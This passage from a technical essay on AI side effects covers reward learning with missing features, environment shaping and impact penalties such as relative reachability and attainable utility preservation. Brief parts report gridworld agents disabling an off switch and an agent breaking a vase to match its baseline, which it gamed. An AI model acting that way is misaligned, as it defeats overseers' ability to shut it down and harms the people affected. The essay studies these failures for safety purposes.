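That keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing from the correction, but it does not keep the mug upright. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when $\beta$ is low, the robot could stop and ask for clarification or, in some settings, discard the correction and carry on. Discarding it is dangerous where side effects are concerned, because a correction the agent cannot explain may be its only warning about the rug.

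The method can also fail to detect a missing feature when a known one happens to explain the feedback. If the short route passes near the vase, the agent may conclude that Ana is protecting the vase. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially when it has many possible explanations to choose from. They suggest much more varied human input, until no single explanation fits all of it. Here, Ana would need to demonstrate the task in rooms where the rug and the vase are apart.

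### A missing feature or a careless human

A low $\beta$ can also mean that the person acts at random, rather than that the model is missing a feature. Repeated choices help distinguish the two cases. Someone who chooses routes at random takes the long one five times in a row with probability $0.5^5$, or about 3%, but Ana takes it every time the rug is on the short route.

The same idea works for approvals. Suppose a careless overseer who doesn't mind the rug presses the wrong button 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. If the agent puts the box back and repeats a rejected push three times, the chance that she rejects it every time is only 1 in 1,000. Carelessness makes her answers vary even when the true situation is the same, whereas a missing feature makes them vary only between different true situations that the agent represents identically. This comparison requires recreating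 the true situation, which a designer with a camera in the room can do more reliably than the agent.

Once a rejection proves stable, the designer can look for its cause by changing one thing at a time. If Ana accepts the same push after someone rolls up the rug, the rug was the reason for her rejection. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same logic, with people moving an object while the robot's motion stays fixed.

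The agent needs to separate feedback by person before checking whether a feature is missing. If it pools labels from Ana and Ben, who disagree about the rug, it will see contradictions even when its representation includes the rug.

*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical method for separating mistakes caused by missing perception from those caused by carelessness. An observer watches an agent or a person make mistakes and infers which features the performer cannot perceive and how often the performer acts at random. Unlike random mistakes, those caused by a hidden feature follow a pattern, because they are what a competent performer would do after guessing that feature wrongly.

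In a simulated grid, an agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it could not perceive colour and took random actions 10% of the time. After 100 observations, the method assigned 70% probability to the correct answer, that colour was the only feature the agent could not perceive. It overestimated the rate of random actions at 40%.

In a second test, people had two minutes to memorize recipes and then prepared 25 dishes in a mock kitchen where the salt and sugar looked the same. About 7% of their actions were mistakes with salt or sugar, and about 17% were other mistakes. The method identified exactly the two hidden ingredients about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. When the researchers fixed the rate of random mistakes at 1%, the method attributed ordinary forgetfulness to additional hidden features and did much worse. A detector that assumes people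 rarely make random mistakes will report missing features that do not exist. Very noisy data may not clearly show whether a feature is missing, in which case the result depends heavily on prior assumptions.

This method requires an observer who knows the true representation and the best policy. Every candidate for the missing feature comes from the observer's own list, so a designer could use the method to test a suspicion that an agent cannot perceive rugs, but not to discover a missing feature the designer had never thought of.

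People can also neglect a feature that the robot does have. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances, though they do want the robot to keep clear of it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ as proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Bigr),$$

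where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total value of feature $i$ over the demonstration, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the data, so indifference and inattention look the same. Their robot finds the features that vary most across demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot offers a choice between two motions instead, which is easier for the person. In simulation this beat a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few.

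Both methods choose their questions from a list of candidate features, so neither would lead the box-pushing agent to ask about the rug.

### Why silence proves nothing

When an overseer gives feedback as corrections, Saisubramanian and colleagues, like the 2018 blind-spot method, treat every action she doesn't correct as acceptable. But a lack of corrections can never prove that a represented state is safe, because another true state with the same representation may be harmful.

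Suppose a fraction $p$ of the true situations behind a represented state are harmful, and the overseer notices harm with probability $w$. If the situations arise independently, the probability that she lets $n$ actions pass without a complaint is

$$(1-pw)^n.$$

If one situation in 1,000 involves an ambulance and the overseer notices every one, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 actions will pass without a complaint. If she notices only half of them, the chance is 61%. Reducing the chance of no complaint to 5% takes about 3,000 actions if she notices every ambulance and about 6,000 if she notices half.

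Even then, her silence puts an upper bound on how common the harm is only in the situations she watched. Ten thousand approved pushes in rooms without rugs provide no evidence about the first room with one. A lenient overseer may stay silent about dirt she considers minor, and a busy one may have left the room. If the agent records an unnoticed push over the rug as acceptable, it loses the contradictory feedback that could have revealed the missing feature. If the overseer cannot see the harm at all, $w$ is zero, and she stays silent however common the harm is.

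## Adding the missing feature, or changing the environment instead

If Ana stops rejecting a push once someone has rolled up the rug, the designer knows that the rug is the missing feature. If the agent's sensors can detect the rug, a person can teach the agent that feature. Otherwise, somebody has to fit a new sensor or change the room.

Changing the environment can be better than adding the missing feature to the agent's model, even when both are possible. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out that revising a deployed agent's model may mean taking the agent out of service and testing it again, which most users cannot do without the manufacturer. Adding the feature also doesn't help if the agent has no way to avoid the side effect, as when a rug it should not cross covers the whole floor.

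### Teaching a feature from raw state

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a cup over a laptop until a worried person pushes it away. The arm has features for its height above the table and for whether the cup is upright, but none for the laptop. It uses the confidence $\beta$ from the previous section to estimate how well its features explain the push. If $\beta$ falls below a threshold, the arm asks the person to teach it a new feature.

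The person teaches the robot the missing feature with *feature traces*, which are sequences of states along which the feature only gets weaker. For the laptop, the person places the robot's hand directly above it and guides the hand away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions. They don't have to put a number on any state, because the robot learns from the order of the states.

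A small neural network $\phi_\psi$ then learns to turn the raw state into a feature value between 0 and 1. It trains on pairs of states, and models the probability that state $s$ has more of the feature than state $s'$ as

$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(\phi_\psi(s')-\phi_\psi(s)\bigr)}.$$

Within a trace, the earlier state of each pair should have the higher value. This rule alone would allow different scales for different traces, so the method also pairs starting states with starting states and final states with final states across traces, with a target probability of one half. Ten traces of 39 states each, the average length in the robot experiment, give 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 pairs of starts and ends. Many pairs share states, so they contain less information than 7,500 independent comparisons would, but the pairing still makes good use of ten short movements.

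The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero and goes back to the push it could not explain. If $\theta$ contains the weights of the features in the robot's cost, the update is

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(\tau_H)-\Phi(\tau)\bigr),$$

where $\tau$ is the path the robot had planned, $\tau_H$ is the path as the person's push altered it, $\Phi$ adds up each feature along a path, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. When the push reduces a feature's total, that feature becomes more costly. The robot changes only the weight of the feature that the correction altered most, which after a teaching session is the new one, and then plans again.

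Suppose the box-pushing agent has a camera and Ana has taught it a feature that is 1 when the box is on the rug and 0 otherwise. Her correction moved the agent from the short route to the long one, which lowers the feature's total from 2 to 0 and raises its weight $\theta$ by $2\alpha$. The short route now has a penalty of $4+2\theta$ and the long one a penalty of 6, so the agent switches to the long route once $\theta$ exceeds 1. With $\alpha=0.3$, $\theta$ is 0.6 after one correction and 1.2 after a second, so two corrections are enough.

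Ana's own penalty is 10 per push, but an agent with a weight of 1.2 would still push the box across two squares of rug in another room to avoid a detour of three pushes. With the new feature, the agent can learn the right penalty, but it may need more corrections first.

### How well people teach

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on an arm with seven joints. Its raw state contained 27 numbers for the positions of the joints and nearby objects, plus the orientation of the hand. An expert taught six features, and the researchers compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. The features for the table and the laptop needed only four traces. The learned version of the hardest feature, which discouraged the arm from passing over or between two objects, had roughly the right shape but lacked detail.

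Bobu and colleagues had to train each network on positions alone or orientations alone, because networks given both picked up accidental correlations. Similarly, if a rug lay in the same place in every trace, the network could fit the traces by learning that part of the room instead of the rug. To check for this kind of error, they also tested the laptop feature with the laptop in a position absent from the training traces.

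They then gave the arm two known features, one of them irrelevant to the task, and left out a third. They compared their method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from complete demonstrations of the task, using a neural network with access to the raw state and the known features. Teaching the missing feature separately gave a more accurate reward at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more recorded states than the traces. It also produced better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions.

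In a user study, 12 people dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. After practising on one feature, they taught three others with ten traces each. Their features were much closer in accuracy to the expert's than to an untrained network's. The difference between users and experts was not statistically significant ($p=0.096$), but with only 12 participants a real difference could easily go undetected, and Bobu and colleagues expected some loss of quality. Rewards built on the users' features still beat the comparison method, although an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights.

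All 12 participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The study therefore does not show whether someone who has just pushed a cup away from a laptop could work out what bothered them and turn it into a set of traces.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to a robot that starts with no features. A person teaches the features one at a time, then gives one to three demonstrations that show how to weigh the features. With an expert teacher, this produced more accurate rewards than 10 to 30 demonstrations alone. Both methods led to equally good paths when the reward depended on one simple feature, and teaching features led to better paths only when the reward depended on two or three.

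When novices had taught all the features, the method had no reliable advantage. Errors in several features probably add up, whereas a robot missing only one feature can rely on the accurate ones it already has. The novices were also at a disadvantage because they had to teach three-dimensional movements with a mouse, while the comparison method used expert demonstrations on the real arm.

A rug would be awkward to teach this way because the box is either on it or off it. Bobu and colleagues expect people to find such abrupt features cumbersome to teach with traces that fade gradually. People may also not know how to demonstrate an abstract feature such as comfort. In their experiments, the researchers gave the robot the objects' positions directly and left learning from camera images to future work.

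### Asking a language model for candidates

A designer who doesn't know what is missing could ask a language model what else people might mind. Merker and colleagues mention language models as a possible source of features in *Asking Smarter Questions*, but their method starts with a list of candidates and uses the language model to estimate how likely each one is to be irrelevant. In one of their simulated scenes, a robot carries coffee past a laptop and a person, and the list also includes features for an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. Recognizing that the apple doesn't matter is a different skill from thinking of the laptop when the list omits it, so the gains they measured don't show how often a language model would find a missing feature.

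The researchers could test this directly by deleting a feature that users care about, giving the model a description of the task or a picture of the room, and counting how often it restores the feature and how many useless ones it adds. For side effects, suggesting a useless feature is usually less harmful than missing one that matters. The designer can add a suggested rug feature without knowing the user's wishes, and an agent that follows the method of Zhang and colleagues will leave the rug alone until it has permission. If the feature turns out to be useless, the agent has only asked an unnecessary question or taken a detour of two pushes, whereas Ana's rug gets dirty if the model fails to suggest it.

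To turn a name into a feature, the agent also needs a way to compute from its sensor readings whether the box is on the rug, and a model that predicts which pushes will put it there.

### Changing the room

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call their alternative *environment shaping*. The agent, called the actor, plans its task without any information about the harm it causes. The designer, usually the user, can see the harm and change the environment, but doesn't need to understand the agent's model. The actor and designer share only a map of the environment and some examples of the routes the actor plans to take.

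In the planning phase, the actor computes its best policy $\pi$ for the current environment $E$ and provides sample routes. In the shaping phase, the designer uses these to estimate the total penalty for side effects, $N_\pi^E$. If this exceeds what the designer will tolerate, the designer looks through a list of possible changes for the change $\omega$ with the highest utility:

$$U_\pi(\omega)=N_\pi^{E}-N_\pi^{\Psi(E,\omega)}-C(E,\omega).$$

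Here $\Psi(E,\omega)$ is the environment after the change and $C(E,\omega)$ is the cost of making it, in the same units as the harm.

This calculation assumes that the actor will keep its current policy, but a change to the room may lead it to take another route. The designer therefore makes the change provisionally, updates the map and lets the actor plan again. If the actor can no longer reach its goal, or would lose more than a fixed amount of task reward, the designer undoes the change and tries another. The designer stops when the harm is tolerable, when every change has been tried, or when no remaining change is worth making, and then adopts the least harmful arrangement found.

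Suppose Ana's rug covers six squares. In the experiments of Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, removing a rug costs 0.4 per square, which makes 2.4 here. The agent's short route does 20 units of damage with the rug in place and none without it, so the utility of removing the rug is

$$20-0-2.4=17.6.$$

Ana removes the rug and the agent replans. It chooses the same short route, because its model never included the rug, but this time it does no damage. Ben doesn't mind the dirt, so for him the utility is −2.4 and he leaves his rug where it is. The agent still can't tell the two users apart, but it no longer has to, because each of them decides what to do about the rug.

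Ana could also cover the rug with a protective sheet or block access to it, either of which costs 0.2 per square. Both have a utility of 18.8 if the agent's policy stays fixed. But blocking access forces the agent onto the long route, so if Ana allows no loss of task reward, she has to unblock the rug and try the sheet instead. The table compares the total cost of each remedy, including pushes, damage and changes to the room but not the effort of teaching.

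| Remedy | Route | Cost of one delivery | Cost of ten deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Short | 24 | 240 |
| Teach the agent about the rug | Long | 6 | 60 |
| Block access to the rug | Long | 7.2 | 61.2 |
| Remove the rug | Short | 6.4 | 42.4 |
| Cover the rug | Short | 5.2 | 41.2 |

Removing the rug is slightly worse than teaching if there is only one delivery, but better from the second delivery on, because the agent can keep using the short route. This assumes that 2.4 includes whatever Ana loses by living without her rug.

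### The guarantee and its conditions

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that shaping never leaves more harm than there was at the start, because the designer first measures the harm in the original room and replaces that room only with an arrangement in which the agent does less harm. The remaining harm may still be more than the designer would like, because the list may contain no change that is both effective and easy enough to make.

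The proof assumes that the designer knows the actor's exact policy and can test every change. In practice, the designer sees only a sample of routes and may miss rare accidents. In the simulated box-pushing task, each action has a 10% chance of sliding to the right. If only one push on a route could slide the box onto the rug, there is a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that the designer would observe five deliveries without seeing the accident. With fifty deliveries, the chance is about 0.5%.

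A change to the environment is easier to predict if it is *policy-preserving*, meaning that it leaves the agent's policy as it was. This is guaranteed when the policy doesn't depend on any feature the designer alters. Removing the rug meets this condition because the agent's representation omits the rug, so the agent needs neither a new plan nor new tests. Moving the rug off the short route is also policy-preserving, but it protects the rug only while the agent keeps to that route, whereas removing or covering the rug works for every route.

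Saisubramanian and colleagues add that a designer who doesn't know the agent's model may not be able to predict which changes will preserve its policy. A permanent change can also interfere with later tasks or other agents. For instance, a barrier around the rug would keep out a robot that has to vacuum it.

### Tests of environment shaping

In the box-pushing simulation, the designer could choose from 24 changes to the environment to protect a rug and a vase. It needed at most five sample routes to find a change that prevented all the damage without making the agent's task longer. Testing only three dissimilar changes worked about as well as testing all 24. Shaping the environment also worked when the agent had no route that avoided the damage.

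The comparison agent could learn from up to 500 approvals and rejections, but it had no feature for the surface. In the 2021 paper, it reduced the damage somewhat if it generalized from this feedback to new situations. In the 2022 paper, it did not reduce the damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute this failure to the missing feature and to a rule against taking a longer route.

They also simulated cars that damage themselves or jolt their passengers by driving fast through potholes. The designer could fill potholes or lower speed limits. When the cars were allowed up to 25% higher travel costs, a designer that tested every change prevented all the harm after seeing ten routes. One that tested only four changes prevented only some of it. Shaping had a further advantage in a version with up to 300 cars, because a filled pothole protects every car that passes, whereas feedback requires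 somebody to supervise each car.

In these simulations, the designer was a program that already had the penalties and the list of changes, so the results show that the search works once somebody knows about the harm, but not that people would make good choices themselves. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about their willingness to make such changes, with 180 valid responses for each setting. About 74% said they would put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 64% of those said they would pay $10 for one. For a self-driving car, 92.5% said they would install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed. Respondents were stating their intentions just after the researchers had told them about the side effects.

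### Penalties from a better-informed supervisor

A person or program that has information about the harm can also tell the agents what to avoid, without changing the environment. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) applies this to robots that do no harm individually but cause problems together, for example by carrying several large shelves through a narrow corridor that people need to use. A central program calculates a joint penalty $R_N(s)$ for the robots' combined state and divides it among them. Each robot then plans separately, using its own share of the penalty.

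The program gives larger shares to robots that could have done more to reduce the harm. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it computes

$$b_i=\tfrac12\Bigl(R_N^{*}+R_N(s)-\min_{s'}R_N(s')\Bigr)$$

for each robot $i$, where $R_N^{*}$ is the largest possible joint penalty and the minimum covers the alternatives open to that robot while the others stay as they are. It then divides the joint penalty in proportion to these values. Suppose two robots incur the maximum penalty of 6. The first could have lowered it to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf, while the second could not have lowered it at all. Their values are 5 and 3, so the first receives a penalty of 3.75 and the second 2.25.

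In an experiment with two real robots on a map where some harm was unavoidable, the share of harmful states they encountered fell from 40% to 10%. An older way of dividing the penalty reduced it only to 39%.

Unlike the box-pushing agent, these robots had the variables they needed to avoid doing harm. In the simulated tasks, each robot's state already recorded whether it was near a coral, a rubbish bin or a narrow corridor, depending on the task. They didn't know, though, that their combined actions did harm there. A supervisor's penalty still has to refer to something in the agent's representation. A supervisor who could see the rug could penalize having the box on the squares it covered, but this would work only until somebody moved the rug.

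### Somebody has to know about the damage

Teaching, shaping and supervision all depend on a person who already knows about the side effect, or on a program that has learned about it from such a person. Bobu and colleagues' robot asks for feature traces only after a person corrects it. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's central program needs a model of the harm, which its designers build in or obtain from human feedback. In environment shaping, the designer can reduce only the harm she measures. If Ana never notices the dirt, she has no reason to correct the agent, and she estimates the damage as zero. Removing the rug then has a utility of −2.4 for her, as it does for Ben, so she leaves it on the short route.

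## Using a penalty that does not depend on the user's values

A designer can penalize an agent for reducing what it can do afterwards, even if nobody has noticed the damage. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it or carry it to another shelf, whether or not anyone has mentioned the vase. This kind of penalty is value-agnostic because the agent computes it from lost options, without information about what the user cares about.

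Three such penalties are relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task penalty. In small simulations, they protect objects that the task reward does not cover. But the agent computes each penalty from its own representation, so the penalty protects the rug only if the agent can predict that damaging the rug will affect something the agent represents.

### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

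Earlier methods rewarded the agent for staying able to return to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this reward treats all irreversible changes alike. Once the agent has broken one vase, it cannot return to the starting state, so breaking a hundred more does not reduce this reward any further.

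Their alternative measures how many states the agent can no longer reach, and how much harder the others have become to reach. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\bigr],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ makes distant states count for less. If $\gamma_r=1$, distance doesn't matter, and $R$ is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get to $y$. Relative reachability is the average loss across all states in the set $S$, compared with the baseline state $b_t$:

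$$d_{RR}(s_t;b_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\bigl(R(b_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr).$$

Taking the maximum with 0 prevents the agent from making up for losing access to one state by gaining access to another.

In one test gridworld, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The quickest path pushes the box into a corner permanently. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Neither path lets the agent restore the exact starting state, so an agent that only valued returning to that state chose the corner. An agent with the relative reachability penalty pushed the box to the right, because putting it in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

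The baseline mattered as much as the measure. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a person who was going to eat it. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating it would have changed that state. Changing the baseline to what would have happened if the agent had never acted solved this problem but created another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase was broken in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore favour a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that step only.

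The stepwise baseline has weaknesses too. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that opens a door to leave a house. Unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the stepwise baseline, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. They recommend running the baseline from the start of the task instead.

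### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$. For each one, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the total discounted reward it could obtain by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursuing $R_i$ as well as possible. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives the agent the reward

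$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$R$ is the task reward and $\varnothing$ is doing nothing. The numerator adds up how much the agent's action changes its ability to pursue each auxiliary goal. The denominator puts this total on a common scale, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The absolute value also penalizes the agent for becoming more capable. This is deliberate, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If somebody is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue almost every goal.

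Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary rewards. The possible side effects included pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling an off-switch. The full version, which planned ahead with a perfect model, avoided all of them. A version that learned without a model still disabled the off-switch. Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but Turner and colleagues attributed this to its baseline and its focus on losses, and expect it would pass with their choices for both.

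The random rewards contained no information about what the designers wanted, yet five were enough to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. An action that makes one goal much harder to achieve usually makes many others harder too, probably including the one the designers forgot to specify.

### Rewarding the ability to do a later task

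Krakovna and colleagues reached a similar formula in 2020 by supposing that the agent will have to do a second, unknown task in the same environment. It receives a bonus for being able to do that task:

$$r_{aux}(s_T)=\beta\,D(s_T)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{N_i(s_T)}\bigr].$$

Each possible task $i$ consists of reaching one goal state. $F(i)$ is the task's probability, and $N_i(s_T)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from its current state $s_T$. The factor $D(s_T)$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, which reflects the chance that the task ends at this step. The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks count. Losing part of this bonus has the same effect as a penalty.

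An agent with this bonus has a reason to take the sushi before it is eaten, because an eaten dish is of no use for later tasks. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reference agent that followed the baseline and ended in state $s'_T$. They replace $N_i(s_T)$ with $\max(N_i(s_T),N_i(s'_T))$, so the agent gains nothing by being able to do a task faster than the reference agent. In a deterministic environment, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

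The table shows the average number of undesirable effects per episode. The last column is for a puzzle in which the agent has to collect two coins without getting two boxes stuck.

| Auxiliary reward | Taking the sushi | Breaking a vase | Box in the corner | Boxes stuck in the coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Returning to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
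| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. An agent using the neural network could handle the puzzle but still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward.

### A larger test with a learned auxiliary reward

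Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a harder set of environments in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent walks around the grid creating or removing cells. *SafeLife 1.0* notes that relative reachability and AUP would need more research before they could work in large, changing environments like these.

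Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then adapted AUP to SafeLife. Random rewards over billions of states would have taken far too long to learn, so they used a single auxiliary reward computed from images of the game. The agent first moved at random to collect 100,000 images. A neural network learned to compress a coarse greyscale version of each image into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain after each action, then trained on its real task with the AUP penalty.

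The task reward did not depend on green cells, so damage to green patterns was the measure of side effects. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Removing cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Creating cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
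| Creating cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A simpler penalty on every changed cell often protected green patterns better, but it reduced the task reward. Where cells appeared at random, the agent with that penalty usually earned no reward.

These results are impressive for an auxiliary reward that nobody designed for the purpose, but they varied a good deal. In a separate series of runs on the first task, AUP's default settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Most of the tests used the levels the agents had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with more varied levels, though AUP still caused fewer than the agent without a penalty.

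SafeLife tests whether the agent can protect something that its reward omits. The green cells were part of the state the agent used for learning, so the experiment provides little evidence about side effects on things the agent's representation omits. Turner and colleagues note that nobody had yet evaluated AUP in partially observable environments. The encoding must discard most of each image, and a change affects the penalty only if it alters the encoded number, now or later.

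### The rug in a room with ten positions

Suppose the agent can move freely between ten positions, and can dirty the rug but not clean it. We leave out the box and everything else, and set $\gamma_r=1$.

If the agent has a feature for the rug, there are 20 states, one for each combination of a position and a clean or dirty rug. While the rug is clean, the agent can reach all 20. Once it is dirty, the 10 states with a clean rug are out of reach, and the penalty is

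$$\frac{10}{20}=0.5.$$

With a stepwise baseline, the agent incurs this penalty once, when it first dirties the rug. The long route takes two more pushes than the short one, so the agent prefers the long route if $0.5\beta>2$, that is, if $\beta>4$. The penalty then protects Ana's rug without anyone asking her anything.

If the agent has no feature for the rug, it represents only 10 states, and it can reach all of them before and after dirtying the rug. The penalty is 0, so increasing $\beta$ makes no difference.

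Now suppose the box also crumples the rug, so the agent can't reach 3 of the 10 positions. The agent still has no feature for the rug, but its model tracks which positions it can reach. The penalty averages over the ten positions, so it is $3/10=0.3$, and the agent takes the long route if $\beta$ is above about 6.7.

We can do a similar calculation for attainable utility. We give each state a random reward between 0 and 1 and let the agent settle in the best state it can reach. If it can reach $n$ states, its reward is $n/(n+1)$ on average.

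| What the agent's model contains | States in reach before | States in reach after | Relative reachability penalty | Average loss with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and dirt | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.043 |
| Position only | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Position and predicted blockage | 10 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.034 |

The two measures need very different weights, but both are zero when the agent represents only its position.

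The value of 0.3 requires the agent to predict the blockage *before* it pushes the box, which is a strong condition. In a familiar room, it might have learned that pushing a box onto certain squares causes a blockage. In a new room, it might know only that one push in ten blocks three positions. The expected penalty is then 0.03 for every push, or 0.12 for the short route and 0.18 for the long one. As with averaged feedback, this favours the short route, which crosses the rug.

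Discovering the blockage afterwards doesn't help if the agent replaces its old map with a new one. It will use the new map for both terms of the penalty, so the three positions will be unreachable from the baseline too, and the difference will be 0. The estimate that Krakovna and colleagues used in their 2018 experiments fails differently. It adds a connection between states whenever the agent finds one, but as they describe it, it never removes a connection that has stopped working. An agent that had already visited the three positions would still count them as reachable.

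### When a penalty can respond to an unrepresented change

The same reasoning applies to all three penalties. Let $z=\phi(s)$ be the represented state, and let $m$ be anything else the agent's model keeps, such as a map or a memory of earlier observations. Let $\hat V_x(z,m)$ be the agent's estimate of how well it could achieve $x$, where $x$ is a state to reach, an auxiliary reward or a future task. Each penalty depends on comparisons between the values

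$$\hat V_x(z_b,m_b)\quad\text{and}\quad\hat V_x(z,m),$$

where the subscript $b$ marks the baseline.

Suppose two pushes differ only in whether there is a rug under the box. If the agent has the same $z$ and $m$ in both cases and predicts the same consequences, every $\hat V_x$ is the same, so both pushes receive the same penalty. A penalty computed on the representation can therefore respond to an unrepresented change only if the agent predicts consequences for represented states or auxiliary rewards. Adding auxiliary rewards doesn't remove this restriction, because each is also a function of what the agent represents.

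Learning the values from experience doesn't avoid the problem either. Model-free AUP updates its estimate for an action using the auxiliary reward it receives and its estimate for the next represented state. If the agent represents only its position, a push leads to the same represented state whether or not the rug crumples. If the agent later earns less auxiliary reward near the blockage, it will lower its estimates for those positions, but it can't trace the loss back to the push that caused it.

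### Is a penalty of zero a mistake?

A defender of these methods could reply that zero is the correct penalty. Turner and colleagues designed AUP to measure changes in the agent's ability to pursue goals, and dirt on the rug doesn't change that ability if it has no bearing on any goal the agent could pursue. The defender could add that serious damage rarely stays isolated. Broken factory equipment, for example, hinders the production of many different products, so even a crude representation may contain some sign of it.

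Turner and colleagues also suggest making the penalty more sensitive by training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make products, and reusing what it has learned as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. They speculate that a few relevant goals like these would produce cautious behaviour even if the agent can observe only part of its environment. An agent that had learned to clean rugs would have a reason to keep them clean, but it would have needed some way to detect dirt to learn this, so its representation would already include the rug.

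Saisubramanian and colleagues conclude in their survey that attainable utility and future-task methods are "not directly applicable" when the agent's representation doesn't match the environment. This is right for the dirty rug but slightly too broad for the crumpled one, where the agent can predict a consequence and act on it without representing the cause.

The defender's reply is right about the agent's abilities, but Ana wants the penalty to protect her rug. These methods measure what the agent can do, using its own actions and model. Dirt on the rug may not limit a robot that only pushes boxes, but it leaves Ana without a clean rug for her guests.

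The two can also differ when the agent does represent the rug. If Ana could wash out the dirt in five minutes but the robot cannot, the robot still incurs the full penalty of 0.5. If the robot has a carpet cleaner, it can return to a state with a clean rug at any time. With $\gamma_r=1$, it incurs no penalty for dirtying the rug and has no incentive to clean it afterwards.

An agent that preserves its own options may even reduce other people's, as the agent that took the sushi did. In their SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues mention an alternative called empathic deep Q-learning, which aims to preserve value for another agent in the environment. To protect Ana's options this way, the robot would need a model of what she can do with her rug, so it would again have to represent the rug.

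### If the user will correct the agent later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) sets out conditions under which preserving options is best. In the paper's *delayed-specification game*, the agent starts with a probability distribution over what the user might want. The user later reveals the true reward function, which the agent pursues from then on. Before that, the agent has to balance what it expects the user to want against its ability to do well once it finds out.

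If the user reveals the true reward with probability $p$ at each step, the agent should maximize

$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)]+p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)],$$

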